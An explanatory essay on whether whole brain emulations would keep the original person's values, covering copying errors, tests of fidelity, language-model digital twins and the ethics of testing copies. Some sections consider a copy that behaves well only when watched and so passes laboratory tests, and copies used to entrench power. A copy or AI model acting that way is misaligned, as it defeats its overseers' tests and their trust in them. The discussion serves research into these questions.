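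Another approach is to train a model on recordings of brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to collect such data over five years, though its feasibility is in doubt. A model trained this way might match the recordings without working as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues would call such a model a simulation. They also rated existing brain models on ten measures, and none scored highly on all of them.

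### A human, this human, the same person

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, list several levels of success. Three of them matter most here.

| Level | What the emulation achieves | What this implies about values |
|---|---|---|
| Species-generic (4) | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning | It has human values of some kind, perhaps not the original's |
| Individual (5) | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills | Nothing definite |
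| Personal identity (6c) | It is the original person, or a continuation of them | It depends on what makes someone the same person |

Typical human behaviour includes both kindness and cruelty, so a copy of a kind woman could reach level 4 and be cruel. Level 5 is more demanding, but its criteria cover memories and skills but not values. After his operation, EVR kept his memories and most of his skills, and his brain was presumably still more like his old brain than like anyone else's. A copy that had changed as much as he did would probably reach level 5.

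Sandberg and Bostrom leave personal identity aside because it is poorly understood and hard to test. A book chapter also called *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) argues that scanning a brain's structure and rebuilding it would not preserve the person's identity. If so, a copy could have all the original person's values but be a different person.

All these levels depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that a model can ignore everything below a certain size. A programmer can predict what a computer will do without following the electric currents in its chips, but nobody can predict turbulent water without modelling the smallest swirls. Emulation is feasible only if brains are more like computers in this respect. Most experts at the workshop behind the 2008 report thought that a model would need to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps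 the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

Some abilities might also require a more detailed emulation than others. A model too coarse to reproduce someone's moods might still reproduce their mental arithmetic, and would then seem more successful than it was.

### What each gap would resemble

Like many adults who lose the vmPFC, a copy without one would probably know right from wrong but be unreliable, indecisive and more willing than the original to harm one person to save several. It might struggle even with trivial choices. Edge's *Caring Machines* says that EVR, whom it calls Elliott, had trouble deciding what to eat for lunch or which colour of pen to use. A copy without a hippocampus would more likely stay considerate, as H.M. did, but forget its promises.

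However, engineers probably wouldn't leave out the vmPFC entirely. They might substitute a generic version based on other people's brains, a situation no patient has ever been in. If this region learns over a lifetime how much different things matter, the copy might make decisions easily but with someone else's priorities.

A missing tract is a more likely accident. To map a brain, researchers cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and follow each fibre from one slice to the next. A fibre that ran straight for 4 centimetres would cross a million slices 40 nanometres thick. Even if tracing went wrong once in a million slices on average, about 63 per cent of such fibres would contain at least one error. Proofreading would correct many of these errors, but long connections would still be more at risk than short ones.

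The closest human cases to an incomplete emulation are people with damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, some of whom began committing crimes. A copy without this tract might still know what cruelty is and be able to weigh its options, but have trouble using that knowledge to make decisions. This prediction is weak because most people with this damage don't become criminals. The comparison is also limited because tracing errors can connect a fibre to the wrong neuron, which a stroke doesn't do.

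Chemical signalling is probably the easiest part to leave out, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that most current models omit it. The effects of drugs suggest what omitting it might do. Citalopram made healthy people willing to pay more to prevent pain, both their own and a stranger's, and dopamine drugs cause compulsive gambling in some people with Parkinson's disease. A copy with the wrong chemistry might therefore respond too strongly or too weakly to rewards and harms of every kind. The gamblers usually recovered when they reduced the dose, so engineers might be able to restore a copy's old priorities by adding the missing signals.

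But a drug adjusts a system that still works, whereas a copy might lack the system altogether. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, by Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes a mechanism that a copy could miss. When a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts, which make the milk flow. These neurons coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from the branches that normally receive signals, so a map of ordinary connections wouldn't reveal how they do it. Researchers took about twenty years to explain the bursts, even though they knew what they were trying to explain. If feelings such as sympathy depend on similar mechanisms, a copy could lack them, and its makers might not know what to look for.

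The lack of a body might matter less. People who are paralysed from the neck down don't generally lose their concern for others, and people who have lost a gland can often take replacement hormones. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers the missing body a fairly small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely also simulate its senses, its movements and some objects to interact with. *Appendix K*, on the historian Michael Bess's website, argues instead that the copy would need a full replica of a human body and a place in human society.

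A copy with no simulated body would lack the heart, gut and bloodstream that even a paralysed person has, so it would never be hungry or tired. If Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is right, the copy might struggle to learn which new acts are bad ideas, though it might keep what the original person had already learned.

Problems with learning would show up only after someone started running the copy. If its connections couldn't change at all, it would have something like severe amnesia, though even K.C. learned something about his own traits. The copy's values would stay as they were at the time of the scan.

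Faulty learning could be more dangerous, because the copy could begin with the original's values and slowly lose them. The closest human cases are children with early vmPFC damage, who learned little from punishment and grew up with poor moral understanding. A copy of an adult would start with decades of moral knowledge that those children never had, so it should do better at first. But on a fast computer, it might go through years of experience in a few days, leaving people little time to notice the change.

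Some kinds of learning would be easy to miss. People who feel sick several hours after trying a new food often can't bear to eat it again. Byrnes cites research suggesting that a new taste starts chemical changes in some neurons that last for up to eight hours, so that sickness during that time can teach the brain to avoid the food. A modeller who assumed that learning depends only on the previous few seconds would leave this out.

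The last kind of fault is imprecision. Electron microscopes show where neurons connect but reveal few of the molecules that determine how strong the connections are, so engineers would have to estimate many of the strengths. No disease makes every connection slightly wrong. Early Alzheimer's disease may come closest, and people with it usually remain averse to harming others, but it damages some parts of the brain much more than others.

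Brains can apparently tolerate a lot of imprecision. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex. This destroyed thousands of connections, but the neurons' preference for lines at particular angles did not change significantly. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it senses. The harm from imprecision may depend mainly on whether the errors are random or all in the same direction.

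### A weight that is too small

Imagine a chooser that gives each option a score and accepts it if the score is above zero:

score = gain − h × harm

The gain is what the chooser gets, the harm is what someone else suffers, and h is the weight the chooser gives that harm. In the original chooser, h is 1. Suppose that keeping a lost wallet has a gain of 5 and a harm of 8. The original scores this as 5 − 8 = −3 and returns the wallet. A copy with h = 0.2 scores it as 5 − (0.2 × 8) = 3.4 and keeps the wallet.

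Now suppose the chooser faces 1,000 options, with gains and harms spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10. It calculates each gain and each harm by adding up 100 equal parts, each with its own weight. If copying makes every weight wrong by about 10 per cent in a random direction, most of the errors cancel out, and each total is wrong by only about 1 per cent (10 ÷ √100). These are the results for several copies:

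| Chooser | Options accepted | Choices that differ from the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 0 |
| Copy with random errors of about 10% in every weight | About 500 | About 6 |
| Copy with every harm weight 10% too low (h = 0.9) | 550 | 50 |
| Copy with h = 0.2 | 900 | 400 |

Errors of about 10 per cent change eight or nine times as many choices when they all reduce the weight given to harm as when they are random. A scanner that consistently underestimated one type of connection could therefore do more damage than one whose errors were equally large but random.

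With h = 0.2, the copy accepts 400 options that the original would refuse, though its memory and arithmetic are perfect. It knows exactly how much harm it would do by keeping the wallet, and it may remember returning wallets in the past. It still refuses any option whose harm is more than five times the gain, so it would reject the most flagrant wrongs.

This illustrates a possibility but is not evidence about real brains. The result follows from representing concern for others as a separate number, and nobody has found such a number in a brain. Phan and colleagues' κ summarises a patient's choices and doesn't correspond to any known set of connections. Their patients with bvFTD were also more willing to accept shocks themselves, so whatever corresponds to h in real people may also affect choices about their own welfare. If so, an error that reduced a copy's concern for others would probably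 change much else about it.

### A cortex without its drives

Byrnes's theory of the brain implies that a copy could lose much of its concern for others even if its makers copied the cortex perfectly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts with random connections, so all its knowledge comes from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes. A 2024 version of the paper also places the amygdala and cerebellum in the learning part.

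Byrnes compares the steering part to the reward signal in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns it rewards. The steering part makes pain bad, and makes food good when a person is hungry. Byrnes thinks it also contains innate social drives, which eventually lead to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of justice. *Social drives 1* describes a possible "compassion / spite circuit" made up of several groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet identified the whole circuit.

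If this is right, the parts of the brain that matter most for values may be the hardest to copy. The cortex has a fairly uniform structure, while the hypothalamus contains many small circuits that do different jobs in different ways. It's also easier to check whether a copy can solve problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. Engineers might therefore produce a working cortex first and connect it to a crude substitute for the rest of the brain, which it would need because a cortex can't stay awake without signals from the brainstem. If they didn't understand the social drives, they would probably leave them out of the substitute.

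Such a copy might still care about people, because an adult has spent decades learning what to value and much of that learning is probably stored in the cortex. Byrnes himself expects the learned part of a scan to contain a person's desires as well as their beliefs. Someone may start drinking coffee for the caffeine and still enjoy the taste after switching to decaf. Similarly, a person's kindness may begin with an innate drive and later persist without it.

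The medical evidence gives this reply some support. Adults with vmPFC damage usually keep more moral knowledge than people who were injured in infancy, and one man kept his ideas about morality after losing most of his limbic system. But keeping moral ideas isn't the same as caring, and neither example involves losing the hypothalamus and brainstem. McKenzie and colleagues found that 17 of 21 people who work on preserving brains agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths. That would help the argument if values are stored the same way, but the question was only about memories.

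Mandelbaum's distinction between beliefs and motives could explain how a copy might keep the first and lose the second. A belief seems to be any state that plays a certain role in the mind, such as arising from perception and leading to inferences, so a copy with the right connections could have beliefs. He thinks it is much less clear that feelings and motives depend only on their roles. The argument is stronger for feelings than for motives, since a copy that felt nothing might still have what Lewis called cold desires.

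The two sides may also be describing different times. A cortex-only copy might start with its old values and then lose them because nothing reinforced them any more, much as the coffee drinker may eventually get bored with decaf. Nobody knows whether this would happen or, if it did, whether it would take minutes or decades.

### Learning how the brain learns

Some people worried about advanced AI think emulation research could be dangerous long before anyone copies a whole person. They argue that researchers will understand some parts of the brain before others, and that AI developers could use these partial findings. If researchers discover how the cortex learns before they understand what makes people care about one another, developers could build very capable systems without human motives.

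Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning might have a similar effect. If engineers trained the missing parts until the whole system performed well, it would become more capable, but the new parts might not work the way a human brain does. The system might behave like the original in familiar situations but very differently in new ones.

This argument depends on whether emulation requires understanding the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, but not the purpose of every circuit. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, also expects engineers could copy a brain by reproducing how each cell processes signals. If so, they might produce a faithful copy without learning much that would help anyone build a different kind of mind.

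Byrnes doubts this would work, because a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't tell which details matter. He also thinks people who did understand an emulation could modify it, for example by enlarging the cortex and replacing all its drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. He still wants researchers to map the human brain's connections. He expects such a map to be much more useful for understanding the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem than for understanding how the cortex learns.

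AI developers have already built powerful systems without copying a brain, so any extra danger from brain research depends on how much it would teach them. That progress also weakens one of the original reasons for attempting emulation. The Asimov Press essay's writer once hoped emulation would help give AI human values, but became less sure because AI was developing so quickly.

### The half-copied mind

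Someone on an internet forum asked whether copying an emulation might briefly create another person. Halfway through the copying, the new file would contain only part of the original's personality, so it might encode someone with different and simpler values.

An incomplete brain emulation stored as a file almost certainly wouldn't have moral values, because a stored file doesn't do anything, including care about anyone or weigh one option against another. It is like sheet music with the second half missing, which is still a score and not a performance. Bess makes a related comparison in *Appendix K*, arguing that people are like symphonies because they exist only as they unfold over time.

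People under anaesthetic aren't choosing anything, but they still have values because their brains are organised so that they will care about the same things when they wake up. A paused complete emulation may be similar, so it is at least reasonable to say that it has values. Half of an emulation's file usually isn't organised to do anything. If the file lists all the neurons first and then all the connections, the first half may describe billions of neurons with nothing joining them. If it lists the left side of the brain first, the first half may describe something more like a patient who has lost a hemisphere. Whether a new person exists for a few seconds can't plausibly depend on the order in which a computer happens to store the data.

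If someone ran the incomplete file, or if the system started before all the data had arrived, the result might be a working mind with parts missing, which might suffer or treat others badly. Engineers should therefore make sure that the emulation can't start until the copy is complete.

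## How could anyone tell whether a copy had kept the original's values?

Engineers can check that a copy's file is complete by comparing it with the scan, but they still have to find out whether the running copy cares about what the original cared about. Asking it isn't enough, because some patients with frontal lobe damage can say how people ought to behave while behaving badly themselves, and a copy might do the same.

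Suppose the original is a hospital pharmacist who once admitted a dispensing mistake that nobody else had noticed. Her colleagues want to know whether her copy would do the same.

### Four ways to test a copy

Someone could ask a copy of a pharmacist whether it is wrong to hide a mistake. This test is quick, and it would expose a copy that no longer understood words such as "honest", as can happen to people with frontotemporal dementia. But the copy would remember the pharmacist's training, so it could give the right answer without caring about patients.

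Someone could describe a dilemma to the copy, such as whether to report a good colleague's harmless error if doing so would end their career, and ask what it would do. The answer would show how it weighs considerations when nothing is at stake, but the copy might choose differently in a real pharmacy. Dilemmas would also raise false alarms, because people with damage to the hippocampus often answer them differently from healthy people, yet don't seem to become indifferent to others.

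A choice that means giving something up is harder to fake, but the colleagues would have to find something the copy would hate to lose. Money may mean little to someone who doesn't eat or pay rent. Extra running time might work, or a call with her family. They would also need to include choices that affect only the copy, because a copy that had stopped minding any harm, even to itself, could easily look selfish. Unless the pharmacist had faced similar choices before the scan, the colleagues would have nothing to compare the results with.

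Finally, her husband and friends could spend months with the copy. They might notice things no tester would think to check, for example that it never asks after anyone's children. But the copy remembers how she used to talk to them, so it could imitate her even if its values had changed, and a grieving husband may badly want to believe it is still her. He also can't see what it does after he logs off.

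Nobody has a human copy to test, so this table is a guess from how patients with similar problems behave.

| Fault in the copy | Questions about right and wrong | Dilemmas | Costly choices | Long observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't understand some moral words | Likely to catch it | Might catch it | Might catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Knows the rules but doesn't care | Likely to miss it | Might catch it | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it, slowly |
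| Cares but gives in to temptation | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Cares but forgets its promises | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Might mistake it for not caring |
| Behaves well only when someone is watching | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it | Catches it only if the copy thinks it is alone | Likely to miss it |

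### Letting tests decide what to leave out

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, want engineers to use tests to guide a copy's design while they are still building it. No emulation can include everything, and nobody can say in advance which simplifications are harmless. Engineers must decide how finely to divide each neuron, how precisely to store the strength of each connection, and how often to update the whole model. Updating twice as often typically doubles the computing needed, but updating too rarely can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't.

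One answer is to define fidelity by results. Engineers would give the original and the copy the same large set of tests and compare the two profiles. They could then try different versions of the model and choose the closest match they can afford. A copy that scores higher than the original isn't necessarily better. If the original had dyslexia, the copy should have it too, and by the same reasoning, a miser's copy should be miserly.

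The proposal hardly covers values. Linssen and Koene describe tests of memory, planning, attention, language and maze navigation. They mention prosocial behaviour once, in a list, and don't name a test for it. This gap matters because engineers would use the tests to decide what to leave out. Suppose that simulating a certain chemical signal takes 3 per cent of the available computing power and makes no difference to any maze, memory or language score. Engineers would have good reason to drop it, and if sympathy depended on that signal, they would remove sympathy with it. EVR scored normally or better on nearly every standard test after his operation, so a set of tests like this one might well have rated him a faithful copy of his earlier self.

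Engineers could fix this by adding reports from friends and choices that require sacrifice, which the proposal allows. Linssen and Koene expect the tests to keep changing, and say that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that losing a biological body could change someone's desires and goals, so they suggest running the first tests straight after the upload, which would help to distinguish copying errors from later changes.

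Animals might be a good place to start, because they can't claim to follow rules that they don't. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists a project to develop a kind of Turing test for cloned organisms, using precise models of their behaviour.

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose the copy has a defect that makes it do something the pharmacist would never have done, in 1 of every 200 situations. The chance of missing the defect in n independent trials is:

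chance of missing it = (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it in all n trials, 0.995ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05. That requires n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.6, or 598 trials.

| Independent trials | Chance of seeing the defect at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

Few psychological tests are nearly this long. Yet a defect this rare could do a lot of damage. If a thousand copies each faced 20 such situations a day, together they would fail about 100 times a day.

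Software would be easier to test than patients. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that developers could put many copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. They could finish 598 trials in an afternoon. But if 598 identical copies all turn down the same bribe, that is closer to one trial than to 598, because the trials are not independent.

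The calculation also assumes that the original never fails. Real people do, so testers would have to compare the original's failure rate with the copy's. If the pharmacist hides 1 mistake in 200 and her copy hides 1 in 100, testers would need to put each of them through roughly 4,700 situations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They could do this with the copy, but they could hardly do it with the pharmacist.

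More trials won't help if the laboratory leaves out the situations that matter. Suppose a copy cheats 1 time in 10 when it is sure nobody can see it, and never otherwise. If it is sure of that in 1 situation in 20, it cheats in 1 situation in 200 overall. Yet it could pass a million trials in a laboratory where it knows that someone records everything.

### Copies made from words

Researchers already make much cruder copies of people, called "digital twins", by giving a language model a person's answers or an interview with them and telling it to respond as that person would. These twins contain nothing from anyone's brain, but they are useful for finding out what we can learn by checking whether a copy's answers match the original's.

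In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their political views. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else, then repeated both two weeks later. The results below come from a revised version of the study that uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model never saw a person's answer to the question it was predicting.

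| Measure | Twin with demographic facts only | Twin with interview and survey | The same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality scores (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in money games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Two hours of conversation and a long survey brought the twins quite close to people's own consistency on the survey. On the games, the twins did about as well as predicting that everybody would make the average choice, which gave an error of 0.28. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a similar gap for the team's twins. Measured against people's own consistency, they scored 0.83 on the survey when built from interviews alone, but 0.66 on the games.

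The games are the only tests in the table where choices could cost money, and the twins failed them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The twins' choices were also too close to whatever earned the most money. Training a different model on other participants' responses replaced this distortion with excessive generosity.

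Twins did worse in a broader test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's responses and the twin's averaged 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, random answers scored 0.629, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twins scored 0.748. Most of the full twins' accuracy therefore didn't come from information about the person.

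These results don't directly contradict Park and colleagues, whose twins drew on both interviews and surveys, ran on a newer model and answered more familiar kinds of question. Those twins agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, so they had picked up something individual. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, again found that many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general. It also warns that a low average error doesn't show that a twin resembles anyone in particular.

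This can happen with moral questions. Suppose 90 people in 100 say they would return a lost wallet. If every person's twin says yes, the twins will be right about those 90 and wrong about the other ten, whose values we most need to know. Peng and colleagues also found signs that twins lean towards socially desirable answers, so a callous man's twin may well sound nicer than he is.

A twin could match every one of a person's answers without sharing the person's values. Twins get some answers right by inference. For example, a twin can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss, and answer accordingly. A detective could predict a suspect's behaviour in the same way without wanting anything the suspect wants. A language model can also play a miser and a philanthropist within a minute, though it can hardly have both sets of values.

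Unlike a digital twin, a brain emulation is supposed to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The failures of digital twins are therefore no reason to expect that a good emulation would fail. But they do show that a question-and-answer test can't distinguish an emulation from a good imitation. This would matter a great deal if engineers filled the gaps in a scan by training the missing parts on the person's old letters and interviews.

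### Faithful copies of the wrong people

Even if a test could show that a copy had kept the original's values, those values might be bad. *3. Uploading*, an essay on an internet forum, disputes that a copied human must be safe because it has human values, since Stalin had human values too. The essay grants that most people have some sort of conscience, but points out that caring about one's own life and family is very different from caring about everyone else's.

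In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) therefore ask whom to copy first. They want a volunteer who is content with life, dislikes conflict, cares about other people's welfare and isn't much interested in power. They suggest an age limit of 21 to 65 and would exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressure to take part. They also propose a long training period, like the one NASA gave its early astronauts, so that the selectors could get to know the candidates and anyone with doubts could withdraw before it was too late.

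The training period is probably the best of these ideas, because the rest depend heavily on what candidates say about themselves, and someone who wanted to become a powerful copy would have good reason to seem modest and kind. There is a little evidence that mind uploading appeals to manipulative people. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 adults to read about a scientist who uploads his mind. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, approved of the upload more. Psychopathy scores showed no such link. However, people who approve of uploading in a story might not volunteer for it themselves.

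### Fast copies that change

A copy might pass every test on the first day and still have different values by the end of the month. Shulman describes how developers could prevent this by saving a copy whose motives they trusted, running it for a short time, then deleting the running version and starting again from the saved one. This would stop its values from drifting, but any defect the developers had missed in the saved version would appear in every copy.

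It would also give enormous power to whoever owned the saved version. Shulman imagines billions of identical copies who staff an army, a police force and a civil service and never change sides. They could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Testing an ordinary pharmacist, or her copy in a laboratory, could reveal little about how she would behave with that much power. *3. Uploading* points out that very few autocrats have served their people well, but also that the people who become autocrats may not be typical.

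### Testing a copy that may suffer

A defective copy might suffer as well as cause harm. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes the worry that engineering errors could cause suffering on a huge scale without anyone realising. Some philosophers want to ban research that might create conscious machines, while others think precautions would be enough. Chomanski adds that even a healthy emulation would be as dependent as a small child, perhaps for its whole existence, since anyone with access to the computer could change or erase it. He thinks several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority.

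BioEdge quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on emulation, as suggesting that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. This rule is sensible for a copy that works well. It is less clear what it requires for a damaged copy, which might suffer in ways the original never did.

The rule also makes thorough testing much harder to justify. A convincing test of honesty usually involves deceiving someone, and 598 such tests would involve a lot of deception. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) makes a similar point with the story of Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company assembles from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind barely works for the equivalent of several million years. She then spends about another million in a state like dreaming or psychosis before she can think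 clearly. Once she can, the company confines her, watches her and alters her goals to make her safe. Bradley and Saad argue that steps like these would probably wrong anyone whose interests matter morally, and that developers should wait until they have resolved such problems.

Testers could erase the copy's memory of each unpleasant trial by restoring an earlier version. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls this sort of loss a "partial death" and says it doesn't seem as bad as ordinary death. That may be right for an hour of memories, but erasing them doesn't make the hour itself any less unpleasant. If a copy is defective, pausing it is better than deleting it, because someone may later find out how to repair it.

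### Would a human copy still be safer than other machines?

Supporters of emulation have a reply to much of this. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a way to create software that shares human values simply because it comes directly from human brains. A copy of the pharmacist would start with decades of affection, habit and shame that nobody had to program. Its failures would probably be familiar, and people could respond by arguing with it, appealing to its friends or making it feel guilty.

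This argument is good for a faithful copy of a decent person but much weaker for an incomplete copy, which may have the pharmacist's memories and voice but not her concern for patients. People would trust such a copy because it seemed familiar, and might check it less carefully than an obviously alien machine. *3. Uploading* also argues that even a perfect copy sets too low a standard, because every human has selfish interests, while a machine could in principle care only about other people. The essay accepts that building such a machine looks very hard.

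A good human copy might well be closer to human values than most other machines, but its makers couldn't assume their copy was good. They could at least run a single copy at ordinary human speed, with no power over anyone, for as long as the pharmacist's friends needed to get to know it. That would give up most of the copy's commercial advantages, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.
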